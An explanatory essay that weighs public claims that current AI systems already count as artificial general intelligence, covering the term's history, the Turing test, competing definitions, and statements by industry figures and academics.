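# Do Existing AI Systems Already Count as AGI? Judging the Claim under Capability-Only Definitions

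## What AGI means and what a capability-only definition leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with intelligence as general as a human's. AI researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s for their field's original aim, and technology companies now use it for a product they hope to sell. Nobody has settled what "as general" requires. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that its new model Astra meant AGI had arrived or was close. The science journalist George Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines had met some older definitions of AGI years earlier but still lacked essential faculties that other definitions require.

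Anyone who says that AGI exists is making two claims, one about what a particular system does and one about how much a machine must do to count as AGI. People can agree on the first and disagree on the second. In 2023, for example, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the two sides of the debate over that report largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

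### Where the term came from

The oldest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people at running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

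The phrase spread instead from the title of a book. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel rejected "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

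The word "general" was a criticism of programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 but could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers felt colleagues who built such programs had lost sight of broadly capable machines, and "AGI" was their way of returning to that goal. Goertzel called the other kind of program "narrow AI". Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term a pejorative because it implied that everybody else was wasting their time.

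Goertzel conceded from the start that no real intelligence is totally general, and that systems only have more or less generality. Some critics think this concession makes the term untenable. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player ever, whom an ordinary computer program beats easily. They may be right about humans. But if the claim is that a machine is as general as a person, human ability is the standard, however specialised people are. The objection is therefore stronger against the term "general" than against comparing machines with people.

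### Turing's imitation game

Half a century before Goertzel's book, the mathematician Alan Turing had worked out how to judge a machine by its conversation alone. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, points out that Turing had tried out a restricted form of the test in an earlier paper, "Intelligent Machinery", but the 1950 paper is the main statement.

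Turing had already left out most of what later definitions leave out, and he gave reasons. Players in his imitation game communicate by typed messages, so looks, voice and strength don't affect the result. He saw this as an advantage because it separates physical from intellectual capacities fairly sharply. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not properly describe how they worked. Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor, held that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks either. Examiners find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote by asking questions and listening to the answers, and Turing saw no reason to treat a machine differently.

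Turing admitted that his imitation game is lopsided. A machine might think quite differently from a person and lose, so a loss proves little. He thought this objection would not matter if a machine won. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was only a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark, and five minutes of conversation tests very little of what a person can do.

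### Model, harness and agent

Each system now in dispute is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train first to predict the next word of a text and then to answer questions, reason and use tools. On its own, an LLM takes in text and produces text. Engineers connect it to a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes, runs the programs it writes and passes back the results. An agent is a model and harness set up to take a series of actions towards a goal.

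The verdict can depend on whether the claim is about a model alone or an agent, here the same model in a harness that can run code. Suppose a firm wants the total of a ledger with forty thousand entries. The model alone has to generate the digits of the answer as likely text, and it will probably get some of them wrong. The agent can write a few lines of Python, run them, and get the right total. A definition of AGI that covers a few thousand such tasks could easily exclude the model and include the agent, but most public claims don't specify which one is supposed to be AGI.

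People draw opposite lessons from this. One speaker at the World Science Festival credited the harness with most of the progress of the last couple of years. He described it as classical, rule-based AI under another name, and took its success as evidence against the idea that ever larger models would be enough. Musser reports a more favourable reading from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who holds that AGI is already here. On that reading, language gives a model access to ever-broader abilities, and calling on other software to cover its weak spots extends them further.

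Both can be right, because they are discussing different claims. Each task that needs a harness counts against the claim that a large enough model is AGI by itself, but not against the claim that some machine has general intelligence, because the harness is part of that machine. People use calculators and notebooks too, and a fair comparison gives the human the same tools. But when engineers write a harness for one particular task, some of the intelligence displayed is theirs, and the result is weaker evidence of how the system would do on a task that nobody prepared it for.

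### Five things a definition can count

Definitions of AGI differ most in what they count as the achievement. Five kinds cover nearly all of them.

- What the system can do. Expert surveys have asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a wording that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces to Müller and Bostrom. To apply it, set the machine the work and look at the results.
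- The process behind what it does. In *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025), AGI is a system capable of creating and improving explanatory knowledge without limit. A machine that gave perfect tide times from a stored table would not qualify, whereas one that worked out why there are tides might.
- Action towards goals. Put an agent in a warehouse, then a card game, then a negotiation, and see how often it achieves what it was after. Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence is the best-known version.
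- Economic output. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe: an agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann's threshold is half of all jobs, weighted by pay, though he prefers the name "transformative AI" to AGI. Fletcher and Khan also cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.
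- Speed of learning. Teach two players a board game that somebody invented this morning. The one that plays well after ten games is the more intelligent, even if the other catches up after ten million. François Chollet's definition belongs here.

Actual definitions mix these criteria. OpenAI's charter requires both economic output and autonomy. Gubrud's old definition is mostly about capability, but its clause about acquiring knowledge adds learning, and its comparison with the brain's complexity and speed concerns the machine's internals.

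Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions differently, first by whether a machine must do tasks or learn to do them, and then by how wide the range of tasks is. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) puts lists of capabilities in a separate category, and objects that such a list is never complete and that a collection of narrow skills is not obviously general intelligence. The exact boundaries between categories matter less than the fact that the kind of definition can change the verdict while the evidence stays the same.

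Aguilera Briones applied different definitions of AGI to one deliberately strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support the claim if the tasks were chosen favourably. Definitions based on a full profile of mental abilities, or on learning new skills efficiently, did not support it. An economic definition could not settle the claim without evidence that machines were broadly replacing workers. The exercise shows how much the verdict can depend on the definition, but it is not a finding about today's models, because the systems date from 2024 and 2025 and a single author did all the scoring.

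### What the capability-only kind omits

A capability-only definition uses only the first item on that list. It can still be demanding, because it can require both breadth, the number of kinds of task a system can do, and depth, how well it does each. Musser illustrates the extremes with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but, in Agüera y Arcas's view, already general. Whoever writes the definition decides how much of each to require. The definition leaves out the other properties that people associate with intelligence, and the reasons for leaving them out differ from one property to another.

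The least disputed omission from a capability-only definition is process, meaning how a system gets its results. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the Google DeepMind group that proposed graded levels of AGI in 2023, told Scientific American that process is an important scientific question. Her group set it aside for practical reasons and looked at what systems demonstrably do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives another reason to set it aside: some human mental processes may be irrelevant to machines, and machines probably have some that humans lack.

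Understanding is harder to leave out of a definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues put it outside their scope because they know of no test for it that a machine could fail. But they exclude subjective experience, which is narrower than what most people mean when they say that a student understands fractions. Someone who objects to the omission could mean that a machine with every capability would still lack something essential, which is an objection to the definition. They could also mean that a machine without understanding will sooner or later get things wrong, but that is a prediction about performance, which a good capability test would check.

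Agency includes both carrying out goals given by someone else and setting one's own. An agent in a harness clearly does some of the former. A capability-only definition requires neither for its own sake, though a task that takes three weeks of unsupervised work may be impossible for a system that can't carry out given goals. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition is as easy to apply if it explicitly accepts prompted performance as if it explicitly requires autonomy. If a definition doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough, a judge can't tell whether an answer given on request counts.

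Ideas of general machine intelligence used to include physical skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and a test often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that robots would go on struggling with objects, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This change can be read as lowering the bar to suit the machines, but there is also a principled reason for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind and not the quality of a system's sensors and limbs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris's group took a middle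 position, in which physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it.

Capability-only definitions differ on whether AGI must be able to learn. Morris's group lists learning new skills among the things a general system does. Gubrud didn't require consciousness, but he did require his machines to acquire knowledge. Google's shorter definition, an AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, doesn't mention learning. A model can pick up a rule from examples in a conversation and retain no trace of it the next day, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* leaves open whether that counts as learning.

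### The order in which to take the questions

It is tempting to begin with the test results, since they are concrete and new ones appear every week. But whoever looks at the scores first can pick the tasks that a system already does well and call those general intelligence, which is what Aguilera Briones thinks goes wrong with definitions based on performance. A judge does better to take the questions in this order:

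1. Who is making the claim, and about which system? The answer should name the model, the harness and the tools, and whether the human in the comparison has the same tools.
2. What does the claimant's definition count, and what is the argument that the system meets it?
3. How broad and how deep must the capability be, compared with which people, and how often must the system succeed? Without answers here no system could fail, and passing would mean nothing.
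4. Is it reasonable to leave out understanding, agency, a body and learning? Each needs its own answer, because someone might happily give up the body and still insist on learning.
5. What do the results show about this system, under this definition?

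## Establishing who claims what, and about which system

A public claim that AGI exists has five parts: who is speaking, which system they mean, what definition they use, what evidence they give, and what they stand to gain. Many announcements leave out at least one. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a short example from 6 September 2026, when Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing the model three days earlier.

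The speaker and the system are clear, though crediting the model leaves open what harness and tools it would need. In September Huang neither defined AGI nor mentioned the definition he had accepted in March, a machine that can create a billion-dollar company. His post dwelt on the 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train Astra (he had first written 300,000, then deleted that post). The number of chips measures how much computing OpenAI used, but nobody can work out from it what Astra can do. Nvidia sells the chips, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

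He does have an interest in the claim, but that doesn't make him wrong. Marcus has an interest too, since he has argued in public for years that such models won't lead to AGI and would have something to lose by conceding the point. A speaker's interest matters most when they assert something without evidence, because the listener then has only their judgement to go on. It matters much less if they give evidence that others can check.

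### Two claims with an argument behind them

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, now at Stanford, made their claim in 2023, three years before Huang's post. Their essay for Noema magazine, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, named ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude. Their claim was weaker than the title. They wrote in the first sentence that these models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, and they predicted that people would recognise the models decades later as its first true examples. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable.

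Their definition is mostly about breadth: many topics, tasks and languages, several kinds of input, and the ability to take on a new task from instructions. It requires much less depth. They conceded that the models invented court cases, got simple arithmetic wrong, and were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors despite passing the exams. Citing the essay to show that machines match skilled professionals therefore misrepresents it. Agüera y Arcas had an interest in the claim because his employer, Google, made Bard, but anyone can check the argument.

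The other argued claim comes from four academics at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They concluded in a Nature Comment in February 2026 that current large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, who summarised the Comment for their university, quotes Chen's version of the claim: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

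The word "individual" matters because it sets the human standard for comparison. No single person can do every mental task, so on this view a machine needn't either. Chen's claim is therefore compatible with the best specialists still beating the models in their own fields. The academics are less exact about which systems they mean. "Current LLMs" include many weak ones, but the argument depends on expert-level results that Johnson's summary attributes only to frontier models. The four have their reputations at stake, but Johnson mentions no commercial interest.

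### Huang's billion-dollar company

Huang made his March claim in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Roytburg writes that Huang defined AGI himself. But Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, and Geo News (2026) report that the definition was Fridman's, which makes more sense of the exchange. Fridman proposed that AGI would be a system able to do Huang's job, meaning it could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether that was five, ten or twenty years off. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

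He then explained what he was agreeing to. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." He meant agents like those people build with OpenClaw, an open-source platform. One might create an instantly successful app or digital influencer that many people used for a couple of months before it died away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

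The concession doesn't strictly contradict the claim, because Nvidia is worth thousands of times the sum Fridman named, and a machine might manage a billion-dollar company yet be unable to build Nvidia. The problem is that Fridman had asked for a company that a machine could grow and run, and Huang described one that might fold within months. He also offered an imagined case as evidence. In September Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that until somebody sees a billion-dollar business built by an agent, or by one person with a model, "it's a hypothetical".

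Huang made two different claims within six months. In March he was talking about agents and a commercial test, and in September about a particular model, with no test, so it would be a mistake to count them as two pieces of testimony for the same conclusion. He also doesn't seem to care much for the term. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* reports that he thinks AGI doesn't really matter.

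### Brockman's two estimates

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more careful estimate in the spring of 2026. Asked how close AGI was, he said, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World (2026). He expected the rest within a couple of years. He said AGI would still be "jagged", meaning very strong at some things and oddly weak at others, but at a minimum it would be able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer. He said the models available then fell short because they still struggled with some very basic tasks.

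This definition is usable. It covers only computer work, so a system doesn't need a body, and it sets a minimum level of performance across tasks, so excelling at mathematics can't make up for failing at something easy.

On 3 September OpenAI launched Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Reports differ slightly on how far he went. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and quotes him as saying of its arrival that "it might be about this model". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes a more definite statement, "I think we're there", but also reports that he left readers to decide for themselves. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* cites an account from The New Stack in which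 Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman thinks AGI is here, but OpenAI made no formal declaration.

Brockman may have changed his mind because Astra is a better model. Testing that explanation would mean applying his spring standard to Astra and looking for ordinary computer tasks at which it still fails. The reports don't show him doing this at the briefing. Axios lists what OpenAI demonstrated or said Astra could do: format a contract, book a tennis court, lay out a circuit board, and draft a tax return. The range is impressive, but a list of successes can't establish a floor on Astra's performance because it leaves out any tasks Astra fails.

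OpenAI also has more than one definition of AGI in circulation. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which doesn't mention autonomy or work. The commentator behind the newsletter Tech Trenches (2026) noticed that when OpenAI launched Astra, it published no score for the model on GDPval, its own test of tasks from 44 occupations. A high score wouldn't have proved that Astra met the charter's definition, because GDPval consists of single tasks and a job goes on for months. But GDPval is the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of that definition, so leaving out the score made the claim harder to check.

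It also matters which version of a system is being judged. OpenAI blocked Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities in the versions it released to businesses and subscribers. Someone who claims that Astra is AGI because of everything it can do is therefore judging a slightly different system from someone who tests the product they have paid for.

### Denials, and claims of something beyond AGI

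Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, does not think AGI has arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October 2026 that it could come in 2028 or 2029. His estimates have shortened quickly, from five to ten years in December 2025 to around 2030 by May 2026. In April he said models still fell short of AGI because they don't keep learning from experience, lose track of things over long tasks, and make elementary reasoning mistakes.

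Hassabis and Brockman may disagree less about the systems themselves than they seem to. Brockman's spring standard doesn't include learning after training, whereas Hassabis considers it essential, so they could agree on everything Astra does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Hassabis is also not a neutral witness. He helped build a rival company, and he has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, spoke of AGI in an interview as a goal not yet achieved, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

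Denials of AGI need the same analysis as claims. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". As an example, he said he had asked a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only with three hours of his supervision. This is a fair complaint about reliability. But the model was GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, so the example bears only indirectly on what Huang had said that weekend.

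By November some of the loudest claims had moved on to "superintelligence", which usually means intelligence far beyond the human level. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used neither that term nor "AGI" at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI had just signed agreements. He said that since the start of the year AI had gone from mostly less smart than the smartest scientists to "mostly smarter than them", according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). He added that 10,000 agents running an unreleased GPT model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in about four days. The National could not immediately verify this. If it is true, the system that solved the problem was a group of 10,000 agents, so comparing it with one scientist favors the AI. A month later, in Business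 Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but this prediction is not evidence about existing models.

Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI business, made the strongest claim. On 22 November he wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed the world to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up its own progress. He named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. Musk was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and is perhaps the most famous unsolved problem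 in mathematics. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) treats the problem as solved, but mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj wrote *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026).

Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't establish AGI, although superintelligence sounds like the stronger claim. The evidence comes from one field, and Deep Blue was already better than any human at chess. Raj reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, acknowledges this gap but thinks it is small. In Wang's view, models lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and intelligence is no longer the obstacle. That does little to support the AGI claim under a capability-only definition, because a machine without the know-how for a job fails at the job even if it is intelligent enough.

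Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Part of his objection is about physical skill, which many definitions of AGI leave out. The 20-hour comparison is about speed of learning, which Musk's post doesn't address.

The table covers the main claims and, for comparison, the two cases in which the speaker said "not yet".

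| Who and when | System | What counts as AGI | Evidence offered | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA, Claude | Breadth, including new tasks on request | The range of tasks the models did in 2023 | Google, where Agüera y Arcas works, made Bard |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, February 2026 | Current LLMs | The general competence of an individual human | Conversation, olympiad results, PhD-level problems | Academic reputation |
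| Huang, March 2026 | Agents of the OpenClaw kind | Creating a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one | An imagined case | Nvidia sells AI chips |
| Brockman, spring 2026 ("70 to 80%") | OpenAI's models of the time | Almost any intellectual task at a computer | His own estimate and colleagues' experience | OpenAI sells the models |
| Brockman, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Left to the reader | Demonstrations and test results from OpenAI | He was launching the product |
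| Huang, 6 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | The number of training chips | Nvidia makes those chips |
| Hassabis, October 2026 (2028 or 2029) | Today's models | Human-level flexibility, with lasting learning, memory and consistency | Known weaknesses of current models | Co-founder of a rival company |
| Musk, November 2026 (superintelligence) | None named | Not stated | A claimed proof, still under scrutiny | Owns an AI business |

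The academics provide something in every column that others can examine, and the company heads mostly don't. This is a reason to judge the question on the academics' version of the claim, and to treat the company heads' statements as reports of what they believe.

### What the word was worth in a contract

For several years, a declaration of AGI would also have had financial consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, received a share of OpenAI's revenue, and those payments were to stop once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, Microsoft's licences also covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, and the wording of the charter left much room for disagreement.

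The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, a figure from leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan cite. The figure rests on one outlet's reporting, because The Information broke the story, TechCrunch repeated it, and Tech Trenches relies on TechCrunch. The profit threshold does not work as a definition of intelligence, because a narrow program that traded shares brilliantly might pass, and a machine as capable as any human would fail if competition kept its price down. It makes sense as a contract term because, unlike general intelligence, profit can be audited.

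In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so the decision no longer rested with the company that had the most to gain from it. Microsoft would also lose less if AGI were declared, because its rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

On 27 April 2026, Tech Trenches reports, the companies ended the link to payments by amending the deal so that OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". This account fits Brockman's remark at the Astra briefing, which The New Stack reported separately, that AGI no longer has a contractual trigger. He welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the amendment.

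OpenAI was not calling Astra AGI to get out of paying Microsoft, because by September an AGI claim could no longer end those payments. But the amendment also meant that the claim carried little contractual risk. A year earlier, it would have brought in Microsoft's lawyers and perhaps a panel of experts, with billions of dollars at stake. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI had raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion and confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. The newsletter calls this a sequence of dates, not proof of a motive.

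### Who has moved the bar

According to Musser's article, the meaning of AGI "has slipped". Proponents blame sceptics for raising the standard whenever a machine meets it, and sceptics blame proponents for lowering it to match whatever machines exist.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) make the second complaint against Chen and his co-authors. They write that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that recent writers have weakened the term to mean success on benchmarks or economically useful work. They cite Legg and Hutter (2007), Goertzel (2014), and Hendrycks and colleagues (2025).

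Their history is selective. Gubrud wanted machines that could replace people at work, so a standard based on useful work is as old as the term. A paper from 2025 also can't show what the term meant before its meaning allegedly slipped. Their argument is stronger with Goertzel, who did care about handling the unfamiliar. Whether Chen's group lowered the standard depends on whether one starts from Gubrud's usage or Goertzel's.

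Huang's interview is a better documented case because he lowered the standard within a single conversation. He kept Fridman's billion-dollar threshold but dropped the requirement that the company last.

The Turing test is the obvious example for the opposite charge. People long treated it as the mark of a thinking machine. Johnson reports that in March 2025 researchers at UC San Diego found that GPT-4.5 passed as human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than the humans did. People still argued about AGI afterwards. Even Chen and his co-authors put Turing-level conversation on the lowest of their three tiers of evidence.

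The reason for distrusting the test was on record before this, which weakens the charge of goalpost-moving. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had good reason to welcome a pass, warned that people assume a fluent speaker must be intelligent, and that much cruder chatbots had occasionally fooled judges by changing the subject. The results therefore depended on the judges' habits as well as on the machine.

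It is harder to find a particular sceptic who accepted a test and then dropped it when a model passed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig advised critics to wait a few weeks before "once again" calling AI hype, but they didn't name such a sceptic. Marcus, their main example of a critic, doesn't fit the description well. He says he wrote in 1998 about such systems failing outside the material they were trained on, and he still says they fail there.

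A test can also be stricter from the start than the definition it is taken to represent. Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks for AI, which Roytburg presents as a concrete version of a definition that requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". One task, mastering a new video game within hours, fits that definition. Another, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, is beyond almost all well-educated adults, so a machine could meet the definition and still fail the test.

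Changing a standard is sometimes right, because tests can turn out to be easier than they looked. A correction, unlike a retreat, usually has a reason that predates the awkward result, or that would at least have persuaded someone who didn't know the result. It applies to every system and to people, so someone who says a short conversation proves little about a machine must accept that it proves little about a stranger too. Someone making a correction also admits that the old standard was mistaken and replaces it with one that could still prove them wrong.

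Dropping the Turing test meets most of these criteria. Huang's change doesn't, because his only reason for counting a company that soon collapses was that Fridman hadn't excluded it. According to Tech Trenches, the definition in OpenAI's charter is still in force, so the company has neither corrected it nor shown that Astra meets it. In the spring Brockman offered a standard that a system could have failed on an easy computer task, whereas calling AGI a "spiritual concept" sets no standard that a system could fail.

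## Setting out the argument that current models qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made their case in five pages. Nature had invited the piece as a Comment, so it deals with many objections in a few sentences each. The four academics didn't number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of mental ability. Clear cases, above all people, show how much is enough.
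3. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking, or superintelligence.
4. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, so the same behaviour should count as evidence for a machine.
5. Current large language models behave in this way, at the level of ordinary conversation and at the level of experts.
6. Current large language models therefore have general intelligence.

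The academics start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that this is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". But the academics also name specific domains, in a passage quoted by Salvaggio (2026) in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. They define breadth as abilities in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth as strong performance in them. This list removes most of the circularity, because anyone can check whether a machine does mathematics without first deciding what intelligence is.

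They refine the informal definition because it leaves open the question that Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* puts as "which human?" If the answer is a composite of the best specialists, no actual person qualifies. Nobody expects a physicist to match Einstein or a biologist to match Darwin.

Human specialists do not master every field, so it is reasonable not to demand this of a machine. But a physicist who knows no biology can still read a map, follow a joke and notice a double charge on a bill, as nearly every adult can. The limits of human specialists therefore do not justify overlooking a machine's failures at such common tasks.

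The academics who argue that current models qualify assume that humans have general intelligence, and think Turing would have assumed it too. Some people doubt this premise. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, calls it the important step and isn't convinced that Turing would have agreed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people are prepared for certain mental operations and unable to perform others.

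Psychologists use "general intelligence", or *g*, in a more technical sense. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the name for whatever the results have in common. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without drawing on that literature. Chen avoids the dispute by saying only that models have general intelligence "insofar as" individual humans do. But the correlation between human abilities matters a great deal to the rest of the argument, because it is why we can learn so much about a person from a short test.

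### Three tiers of evidence

The academics don't rely on a single test. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the one before:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

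The academics hold that the leading models meet the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't require the superhuman level because few people reach it. However, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports AI-assisted results from November that may be relevant to that level.

Most adults don't reach the expert level either. The academics count this in the models' favour, because we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But it also means that ordinary people's general intelligence must rest on something other than solving PhD-level problems, and the tiers include little of it. The tiers increase in difficulty much more than in range, so a system could go from schoolroom algebra to a famous proof and still be unable to organise a children's party. "Competent practical reasoning" comes closest to ordinary life, but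 it is much harder to score than an olympiad.

### The 2023 argument and the ENIAC comparison

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued for a similar conclusion in 2023 without using an expert tier. Their case depends on a distinction between narrow and general systems. Engineers train a narrow system for particular tasks, and even one that does several is limited to those its designers had in mind. A general model can also take on a task that a user has just described. One of their examples is finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

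Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found five kinds of generality in the models of 2023. They emphasized the ability to follow new instructions, because it extends a model's range beyond its training data to whatever a person can describe.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought ChatGPT and its contemporaries were already general, as ENIAC was, even if later systems would improve on them. ENIAC could carry out instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops, and choose between them according to a condition. These abilities made it a general-purpose machine, unlike predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer, and later computers improved on it.

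The analogy with computers works better for breadth of ability than for depth. Generality in a computer has an exact meaning, drawn from Turing's earlier work. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory, so a slow one gets the same answers as a fast one, only later. A language model that invents a court case gives a wrong answer, which is a different failing from slowness. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that neural networks can in principle learn to approximate any function a computer can compute, but showing that a suitable network could exist doesn't establish that ChatGPT is one.

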